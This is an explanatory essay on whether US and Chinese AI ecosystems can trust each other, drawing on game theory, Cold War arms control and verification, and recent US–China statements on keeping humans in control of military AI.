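# Can rival national AI ecosystems trust each other, or only manage the gap between them?

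## What trust between rival AI ecosystems means, and what the gap is

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Each has an AI ecosystem, meaning its AI companies, researchers, chips, data centres, users and rules. The American ecosystem includes the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the chip designer Nvidia. The Chinese one includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, and its companies often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For years researchers from both countries met at the same conferences, and companies in both still depend on a worldwide supply chain, but the two ecosystems have drawn apart. Washington limits the chips that China may buy, Beijing regards those limits as an attempt to hold back its development, and each government suspects that the other country's AI products have security flaws.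 Yet in 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The question is whether the two ecosystems can come to trust each other, or whether the realistic aim is to manage the gap between them, which means limiting the harm that rivalry and difference can do without expecting either to end.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why this matters. It describes three risks of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals the most competent people at most cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable. A country that starts such a race may lose it. The race may also cause a war, because leaders would have less time to decide in a crisis and more reason to fear that the other side was about to gain a permanent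 lead. And both countries may lose control of the AI itself, since developers in a hurry spend less on safety. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a danger that would exist even without a race. One country's AI system could malfunction in a way the other country mistakes for an attack. Where suspicion is high and the systems act fast, there may be little time to find out what happened.

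### Trust as a belief about preferences

*Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025) compares several dictionary definitions of trust. The Cambridge Dictionary defines trusting people as believing that they are good and honest and will not harm you. The Modern Chinese Dictionary defines the Chinese word, *xinren*, as believing in someone enough to entrust them with responsibilities. Both standards are high, and if trust between Washington and Beijing had to meet either one, the two countries' AI ecosystems clearly could not trust each other.

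The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust more narrowly, as the belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", and mistrust as the belief that it "prefers to exploit one's cooperation" (quoted in Van Milders, *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, 2012). For AI, then, trust is one side's belief that the other prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the first side's restraint. This belief comes in degrees. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), which tests Kydd's theory in a laboratory, treats trust as the probability a state assigns to its counterpart having benign preferences.

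Trust in this sense does not require goodwill. A Chinese government that did not care about Americans would still deserve American trust if it feared runaway AI enough to prefer that both countries slow down. Deserving trust is also separate from getting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this distinction for people, describing trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. An untrustworthy state exploits a rival that trusts it. If two trustworthy states don't trust each other, they arm against a threat that neither poses, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma.

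Reliance is different again. One government can count on another's restraint because the other lacks the chips to race or fears retaliation, but only while the shortage or fear lasts. Politicians sometimes prefer this to trust. Van Milders recounts that when Ehud Barak, then Israel's prime minister, was asked whether he trusted the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, he replied that the real question was whether some agreement would leave both sides better off.

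Verification means using evidence, rather than the other side's word, to check that it keeps an agreement. It concerns conduct, so an inspector might establish that a data centre is not training a forbidden model without learning whether the government that owns it would have liked to train one. Verification can still partly substitute for trust. But the political scientist Aaron Hoffman, whom Van Milders also discusses, argues that states prefer trusting relationships because cooperation without trust needs more monitoring, which is expensive.

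### Two kinds of gap

A capability gap is how far one country's best AI systems are behind the other's, usually measured in months. Such gaps can shrink quickly. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Moonshot AI's newly released open-weight model, Kimi K3, came to the best American systems.

Divergence is the difference between ecosystems in rules, hardware, standards and political aims, and it can't be measured in months. According to Xiao, at official talks in Geneva in 2024 the Chinese side stressed AI development, objected to trade restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead on governance, while the American side stressed safety risks and Chinese misuse of AI. Two countries could disagree on all of these points even if their models were equally good.

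Closing the capability gap may widen the divergence. After Kimi K3 came out, the debate in Washington turned to whether Chinese firms had used distillation (training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones), and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, floated sanctions. Divergence affects trust by making a rival's conduct harder to interpret. Trust also depends a good deal on how much a country thinks it would gain by racing while its rival held back, and that estimate depends on the capability gap, or on what people believe about it.

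### When restraint pays

Suppose two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country. The game is the same for the other country.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome for both countries is mutual restraint. But a country that holds back while its rival races gets nothing, so its choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to the rival holding back. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least 2/3.

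The 2/3 threshold is demanding. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival holding back should still race (an expected payoff of 2.6 against 2.4), and if the rival reasons the same way, both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Trust in Kydd's sense may have to be higher still, because it concerns what the rival prefers, while *p* is the probability that the rival holds back. A rival that prefers mutual restraint may still race because it doubts the first country, so each side also needs some confidence that the other trusts it. If one in ten such rivals would race out of doubt, and every exploitative rival races, trust has to reach about 0.74 before *p* reaches 2/3.

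If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would match or beat that only if *p* were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a country certain of its rival's restraint would race, to get 5 instead of 4. Trust would be a mistake here, because each side prefers to exploit the other. Fear of retaliation can still sustain cooperation if rivals play such a game repeatedly, but a race whose winner dominates permanently has no next round. Cooperation then requires changing the payoffs, for instance by making secret breaches easy to detect and penalizing them.

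Game theorists call the version with 3 a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag together or each catch a small animal alone. The version with 5 is a prisoner's dilemma. Whether trust could help the United States and China at all depends on which game they are in.

### The dispute over the payoffs

People who think that winning the AI race would let the winner dominate its rivals are in effect describing a prisoner's dilemma. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls their view the dominance doctrine. They expect AI to do most AI research at some point. Each improvement would then speed up progress, the leader's advantage would grow by itself, and the leader could turn it into weapons against which rivals had no defence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays on the subject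 were read in Washington, thought a lead of mere months might be decisive. On this view, a country gains enormously if it races alone and faces catastrophe if it holds back while a rival races.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept much of this picture but argue that it does not support racing. They start with prisoner's dilemma payoffs and revise them in three steps. The last column of the table below applies the previous game's arithmetic to their numbers.

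| Stage of the argument | Both restrain | Racing alone | Both race | Restraining alone | Probability of the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is enough |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| Doubting the winner's prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty |
| Counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

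The first revision lowers the value of racing when both sides race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five risks: AI that escapes control, misuse by whoever commands it, preventive war, disruptions that build up to a collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Better technical control of AI would deal directly with only the first. A race would also make that control harder to achieve, because if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

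Their second revision is that being one step ahead may not be enough to win dominance. A country might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15, and the rival can prevent that by stealing a model, distilling it, or sabotaging the data centre where it runs. The final revision raises the value of mutual restraint, on the grounds that cooperation (and perhaps deterrence) would reduce the dangers and need not make war more likely.

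Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the order of the payoffs matters and the exact numbers do not. At the third stage, racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival races. Only the gains from cooperation turn the game into a stag hunt, and those gains depend on agreements that the two countries would have to reach and enforce. A reader who doubts that they could will accept the payoffs in the third row instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention, but set aside, the possibility that human extinction might be worse than a rival's victory. If a race between two countries were bad enough, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and neither country would need to trust the other. But a rival racing alone could cause the same disaster, which would make restraining alone less valuable too.

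Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, give a shorter argument for seeing AI as a stag hunt. A race, they argue, is a contest for something that only one side can have. AI models are different because one person's use of a model hardly takes it away from another. A company can shut users out, as OpenAI did with users in China, but anyone can run DeepSeek's models. The "stag" is commercial gains and avoiding mistakes such as a spiral of escalation. This argument works well for trade, but less well against the dominance doctrine, which seeks power over the rival, because two countries cannot both have that.

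### Whether China is racing

All of this assumes that there are two potential racers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes that assumption in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in China's public rhetoric, or in public evidence about its investment and concentration of resources.

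Rendall and colleagues agree that there is little evidence that China is racing, and they note that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. American policy is inconsistent. President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but has also let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China. Amadori and colleagues count the Chinese company Alibaba among the established firms now aiming for superintelligence, and Xiao reports that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to discuss AGI in public. But these are companies' ambitions, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about a state programme. He cannot exclude one that left no public trace.

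If he is right, talk of a race could itself start one, because China may begin to race in the belief that America already has. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a potentially self-fulfilling prophecy. In the game, even a China content with mutual restraint holds back only if it thinks American restraint is at least two-thirds likely. Each speech in Washington about winning lowers that estimate, and once it falls below two-thirds, China races even though its preferences haven't changed.

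### Must trust come first?

One answer is for the leading country to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a settlement once it was clear that America would win, and to use part of its lead to work on safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has likewise written that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. The United States would not need to trust China under this approach, but China would have to trust a country about to become unbeatable to keep its side of the settlement. Rendall and colleagues add that China might go to war before the United States got that far ahead.

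Those who want cooperation disagree about where to begin. Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western security thinking treats trust as something that rules, mechanisms and transparency can gradually produce. Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition, so building institutions in a sensitive field amid deep distrust looks riskier than doing nothing. If both descriptions are accurate, the two governments could sincerely want cooperation and still fail to begin it. For example, the United States might propose inspections as a way to build trust, while Chinese officials would want trust before agreeing to them. Western scholars disagree about this too. Hoffman thinks that institutions make trust possible by limiting what partners can do to each other. Brian Rathbun, another political scientist whom Van Milders discusses, asks how states could found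 such institutions without some trust to begin with.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) offers a way out of this circle. He argues that states can reassure each other through costly signals, which are steps that a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to take. They begin with a small step. Its stakes must be high enough that an exploitative state would rather grab the advantage than pass it up, but low enough that a well-meaning state can risk being wrong about its partner. In the model, such a step exists however low trust is at the start.

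Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model by having participants play a two-round version without knowing each other's preferences. Medium-sized stakes worked best, as Kydd predicts, but players with benign preferences cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust held them back considerably. The results partly support both camps, since small steps can build trust but do so less well when there is little to start with, which is roughly the situation of the United States and China. It is unclear whether government officials, who have advisers and intelligence services, would be more or less cautious than the participants.

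Xiao has moved towards the more modest position that the two countries can reduce some risks without settling the question of trust. In April 2025 she called rebuilding a basic level of trust the only way out. By March 2026 she thought "strategic mutual trust" on AI was unrealistic. She proposed narrow technical cooperation instead, such as exchanging information about AI failures and keeping lines of communication open in a crisis, "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". In her September 2026 essay, she still says that progress in official talks depends on a minimum of mutual confidence, and she asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before they meet.

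Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, argues in *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* that the two countries can do joint safety research, report incidents or test models for dangerous weaknesses without shared laws or aligned regulation. He cites as precedent the work that Americans and Soviets did together on nuclear safety.

Bessent took much the same line in November 2026, before a summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" while harbouring "no illusions" about their differences. (His term for the subject was "superintelligence", or SI, which the Trump administration uses for AI in general.)

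The game suggests why this could work where a pause in development would not. A side that restrained itself alone got 0 instead of 2, so restraint required a 2/3 probability that the other side would do the same. A side that sends a warning and never gets one back loses far less. If cooperating alone is worth 1.9 and the other numbers stay the same, a probability of 1 in 11 is enough. Some warnings will do the sender more harm than that because they reveal a weakness, and a government that receives one during a crisis still has to decide whether to believe it.

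## The Cold War: limiting danger between rivals who did not trust each other

The United States and the Soviet Union made dozens of agreements while aiming thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. In 1961 two American strategists, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, defined arms control as military cooperation between "potential enemies" to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, calls this the most generally accepted definition. It includes both limits on weapons and measures against accidental war.

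### A line for emergencies

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word offer from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. By the time it had drafted a reply, a tougher message had arrived. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, had proposed a direct link between the leaders as early as 1958. Negotiations stalled until the crisis, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963. They chose teletype machines over telephones because a leader speaking aloud can lose his temper or phrase something badly, and an interpreter can make it worse.

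A short, urgent message could leave for Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval, according to the Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977). By then the two sides had also agreed on six coded alerts. One of them, "ATOM 222", meant that the sender's missile warning system had picked up unidentified objects and the sender wanted an explanation at once.

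The leaders first used the line in June 1967, when Israel and its Arab neighbours fought the Six-Day War. An *Editorial Note* by the US Office of the Historian counts 20 messages between President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, in six days. Johnson's first reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), left Washington at 8:57 a.m. and reached Moscow at 8:59. On 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin why American aircraft were flying towards the scene. Kosygin passed the explanation on to Egypt.

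Kosygin could check some of what Johnson told him. When Soviet newspapers reported that American planes had joined the fighting, Johnson objected over the hotline and said that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. The Soviet government asked the crews of its ships in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American involvement, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the crews had reported, so American diplomats went on rebutting the charge.

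Simon and Simon think the hotline was a poor channel for negotiation. Messages between the leaders travelled faster than instructions to Soviet diplomats at the United Nations. On 6 June, Kosygin sent a position that the Soviet leadership had settled the night before, but the talks in New York had already moved on. Simon and Simon also suspect that the Soviet side used the line to deceive, drafting Kosygin's first message before the war began to buy time for its Arab allies. Still, they count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War, and both governments kept paying to modernize it.

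### Rules for ships and aircraft

On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes by the American carrier USS *Essex*, killing all of the bomber's crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) recounts that ships of the two navies had been bumping each other and staging mock attacks for nearly a decade. Four years to the day after the crash, the US Navy secretary and the head of the Soviet Navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

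The agreement required ships to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, even when one was spying on the other. They could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights on its bridge. Pilots had to take care when approaching ships, especially carriers launching or recovering aircraft, and could not perform aerobatics overhead. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that the agreement did not affect the size or weapons of either fleet.

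Verification was easy because the crew affected by a breach saw it happen. Complaints went through naval attachés, and delegations from the two navies met every year to discuss them. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how the first meeting began. The Soviet admiral, Vladimir Alekseyev, arrived in Washington without his luggage, which had missed a connecting flight. When he demanded to know where it was, his American counterpart, John Weinel, replied on impulse that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people that Weinel was an honest man whom he completely trusted.

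Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, but they did not stop. According to Bogart's review, Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* lists more than 300 since 1972, including some with the Chinese navy. At 40 a year, incidents would have reached 300 in less than eight years, so either the rate kept falling or Winkler counts only the more serious cases.

The agreement also held during crises. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab–Israeli war, and there was no serious incident. In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of repeated harassment of one of its ships in the Barents Sea, and the Navy's chief considered postponing that year's review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how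 a Pentagon legal adviser talked the government out of postponing by arguing that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow but skipped the lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese search for the wreck, but stopped when the United States protested under the agreement.

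The annual meetings did create trust, but only between officers. An American delegate quoted by Winkler thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement partly because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. That distinction gave the Soviet Navy a reason to behave well at sea, whatever its government intended elsewhere.

### Counting missiles

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) addressed the size of the two arsenals, which the hotline and the naval rules had not. The first agreement, in May 1972, froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 on the American side and about 1,600 on the Soviet side, and capped the launch tubes on submarines. Neither country admitted inspectors. Each relied on its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

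A missile silo takes many months to dig and is easy to see from orbit, but it is hard to tell from there how many warheads the missile inside carries. The 1972 agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries added thousands of them over the following decade. SALT II, signed in 1979, partly addressed this with a counting rule. Once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher of that type counted as carrying them. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments broadly observed its limits until the Reagan administration abandoned them in 1986.

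Satellites also exposed a violation. A companion treaty on missile defence restricted where each country could build large radars, and in 1983 American analysts spotted a Soviet one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government maintained for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the breach in 1989.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The two governments could not verify this by satellite alone, because many of the missiles travelled on trucks and could fit in a shed, so they also exchanged lists of missiles and sites. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction and came back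 at short notice to look for anything left over. American inspectors also permanently monitored a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia from outside, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

### The price of being inspected

If inspection works, it is puzzling that rivals so rarely agree to it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state can remove its rival's fear of secret cheating, the obvious explanation for arms races, by opening its territory. With enough monitoring, they write, "there is no need for trust", since the other side would detect any cheating and respond.

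Their explanation is that monitoring reveals too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. A deal must therefore be open enough to prove that one side is complying, but not so open that the other side gains a military advantage and breaks the deal to use it. They argue that Iraq, one of their cases, obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide.

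Their model also shows how much monitoring is enough. If future gains count as much as present ones, a state that could arm in secret will comply when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is the cheater's gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. If *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, the right-hand side is 4, and the state complies only if *τ* is at least 1/3. Satellites that would spot nine in ten secret silos easily meet that threshold. If they would spot only one in five hidden trucks, the rivals need inspectors and must consider what else those inspectors would see.

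SALT fits this account well. Negotiators limited the launchers that satellites could count and mostly did not restrict what satellites could not see. Coe and Vaynman find that most superpower agreements covered only weapons each side could monitor by itself, and that the trade-off between transparency and security came up in nearly every negotiation. Other scholars put more blame on domestic politics, particularly on hawks who said the other side would cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that the hawks had a plausible argument only because neither government would accept inspections intrusive enough to address their concerns.

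The INF Treaty is a harder test, because the Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for decades. The treaty limited how much inspectors could learn about military secrets. The listed sites had to give up their missiles anyway, so knowing their layout lost much of its military value. The permanent monitors stood at the factory gate and did not see the production line. In 1987 the United States proposed short-notice inspections of almost any suspect site. When the Soviet Union showed that it was willing, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors in American weapons plants and intelligence facilities, and the government settled for inspections of listed sites.

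The trade-off does less to explain the timing, since Soviet bases had held secrets in 1977 too. Vaynman's book adds a second factor, a change in beliefs. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat will not sign an agreement. If political upheaval in the rival country brings that figure closer to 50 per cent, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks that doubts like these "likely enabled" the treaty. On her account, the Americans could sign without trusting the Soviet Union once they were less certain that it would cheat.

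### Gorbachev's unilateral steps

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, made several concessions without waiting for the United States to match them. That April he suspended the deployment of medium-range missiles in Europe. In August he stopped nuclear tests, and he did not resume them until early 1987, though the United States kept testing. In February 1988 he announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. In December he told the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

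American leaders' views of the Soviet Union changed unevenly. Reagan had called it an "evil empire" in 1983, but when reporters in Moscow asked him about the phrase in May 1988, he said he had been talking about another era. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the next president, George H. W. Bush, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over. He suspected that Gorbachev wanted to divide the Western alliance.

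Kydd, whose theory of reassurance came up earlier, counts Gorbachev's larger concessions as costly signals that changed Western beliefs about Soviet motives. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth instead stress Soviet decline, arguing that the stagnating economy could no longer support the military burden. The two explanations conflict because a concession reveals less about a state's motives when weakness could also have prompted it. Suppose an American official in 1988 saw a 20 per cent chance that the Soviet leaders had benign aims, and thought that benign leaders would make such concessions nine times in ten. If hostile leaders would make them only one time in ten, the concessions should raise the official's estimate to 69 per cent. If economic trouble would drive hostile leaders to make them six times in ten, the estimate should rise only to 27 per cent.

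Gorbachev's steps differed in how much they revealed about Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union gave up little by halting nuclear tests, and the Reagan administration dismissed the halt as propaganda because the Soviets had just finished a series of tests. Pulling tank divisions out of Eastern Europe made a surprise attack on the West harder. Economic weakness explains why Gorbachev needed to save money, but it doesn't explain as well why he gave up the forces that most frightened his rivals. Those cuts were the strongest evidence of Soviet intentions, and they came a year after the INF Treaty, when intrusive verification was already in place.

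Neither the trust nor most of the treaties lasted. INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the two countries had no arms control between them for the first time since 1972. Modest agreements to give notice of missile launches have lasted longer.

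### From missiles to models

Some of this applies to AI. Training the most advanced models takes huge data centres full of specialized chips, which governments can find and count. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Gan (2026) says in *Agreements Have a Clock* that cooperation is easier with few players and a large shared stake, and an agreement between the two leading AI powers would have both.

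But counting data centres is closer to counting silos than to counting warheads, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, and a more efficient training method gets more out of each chip. The INF Treaty could ban a whole class of missiles because they had no civilian use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the difficulty states face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones, and AI is a clear case of it.

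Software also worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. A Soviet inspector could look at an American missile without acquiring it, but an inspector who copied an AI model's trained parameters would have the model. Destruction is also harder to prove, since a country can delete a model in front of witnesses and keep a copy elsewhere. A hidden AI project gets faster as it adds chips, whereas a hidden missile remains one missile. In Gan's illustrative model, the time a secret project needs to catch up with a paused leader falls from 12 months to less than six over two years.

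Another difference is that private companies build and run most advanced AI, whereas the American and Soviet governments owned their missiles and commanded their navies. Pedrozo raised a similar problem when he opposed an incidents-at-sea agreement with China. He wrote that civilian agencies were behind most Chinese interference with American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009, and an agreement between navies would not have bound them. Like the hotline, the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 provides for warnings but sets no limits. But a government can warn its rival only about incidents that its companies have told it about. The rival may also have no independent way to check the warning, whereas Kosygin could ask his own ships about the American planes.

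## Promises to keep humans in control of weapons

On 16 November 2024, two months before he left office, President Joe Biden met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both men affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English-language *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) used the same words. Both governments also called for prudence and responsibility in military AI, but did not say what that ruled out.

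The United States and China had never said this together before. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites reports that Washington had to push a reluctant China to agree, and China put the sentence at the end of the main part of its first readout. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said he worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to a machine. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would honour the statement.

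Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described a much broader promise in a CNBC interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of it from the interview. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI (the administration's word for AI) should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These promises differ in scope. The first would cover even the route of a supply truck, while the third leaves open what machines may do once an operation has begun.

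The Chinese account is about AI in general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He did not mention military systems in the remarks Xinhua reported, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, found no military limits in the foreign ministry's account either. The phrase "human control" does not suggest that he had accepted military limits, since the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that he used nearly the same words about AI as a whole at the White House in September.

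Neither government put the military agreement into a written statement after the Shenzhen talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi may well have agreed to it in the room, but the public evidence for that is what American officials have said. The Lima promise, by contrast, is in a sentence that both governments published.

### An officer with twenty seconds

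TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. "Major" could refer to the number of people at risk, the kind of weapon or the political consequences. For example, a drone could start a war by sinking one patrol boat near Taiwan, even though the attack itself would do relatively little damage.

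The United States and China have defined "autonomous" differently in the past. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China described autonomous weapons as ones that operate without human control from start to finish and that nobody can stop. A drone that selects and attacks targets on its own but can be recalled is autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one.

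"Involved" is the hardest of the three words. Suppose a targeting system proposes 1,000 strikes in a day and one officer approves each in 20 seconds. The 20 seconds is an assumption, but the number of strikes is realistic. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the American command in the Middle East used Anthropic's Claude, through a Palantir platform, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

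At twenty seconds per target, the officer in the example finishes in about five and a half hours. Twenty seconds is long enough to compare coordinates with a map and glance at a photograph, but not to find out how old the intelligence is. Spending ten minutes on each target would take 21 officers working eight-hour shifts, so a military can have more careful review if it is willing to pay for more officers and wait longer.

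Whether a human counts as involved depends on the standard. If a person only has to launch the operation, a general who approves the whole campaign in the morning is enough, and the officer isn't needed. If a person must approve every strike, the officer meets that standard. But if the person must be able to recognize a bad strike and stop it, 20 seconds is probably too short. One check is how many proposals the officer rejects. If the officer approves all 1,000, either the system is nearly perfect or the officer's review has no effect.

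China could observe almost none of this from outside. It could count and time the strikes, but 1,000 in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, which is compatible with one hurried officer, 20 careful ones or none. A military that had removed the officer could program a 20-second delay and look the same. To prove that the officer exists and has real authority, the United States would have to show Chinese inspectors its targeting software, records and staffing. The inspectors could also learn from these how it finds targets and how quickly it can react. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in Cold War arms control. The proof would also soon be out of date, because a software update could remove the approval step the day after the inspectors left.

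Even Americans have had trouble finding out what their own military did. In late February 2026, an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its systems did not exchange information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. When Air Force Times covered the inquiries, officials had still not said whether a human had verified the target.

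People can also make every decision and still act on a machine's mistake. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* summarizes a CNN investigation into an analyst at an American special operations command who asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's answer, which combined public information with secret intercepts, wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* recounts that troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials discovered the error. The operation would not have broken the Shenzhen promise, because humans were involved throughout. Humans also called it off, which is a good argument for involving them, but they were nearly too late.

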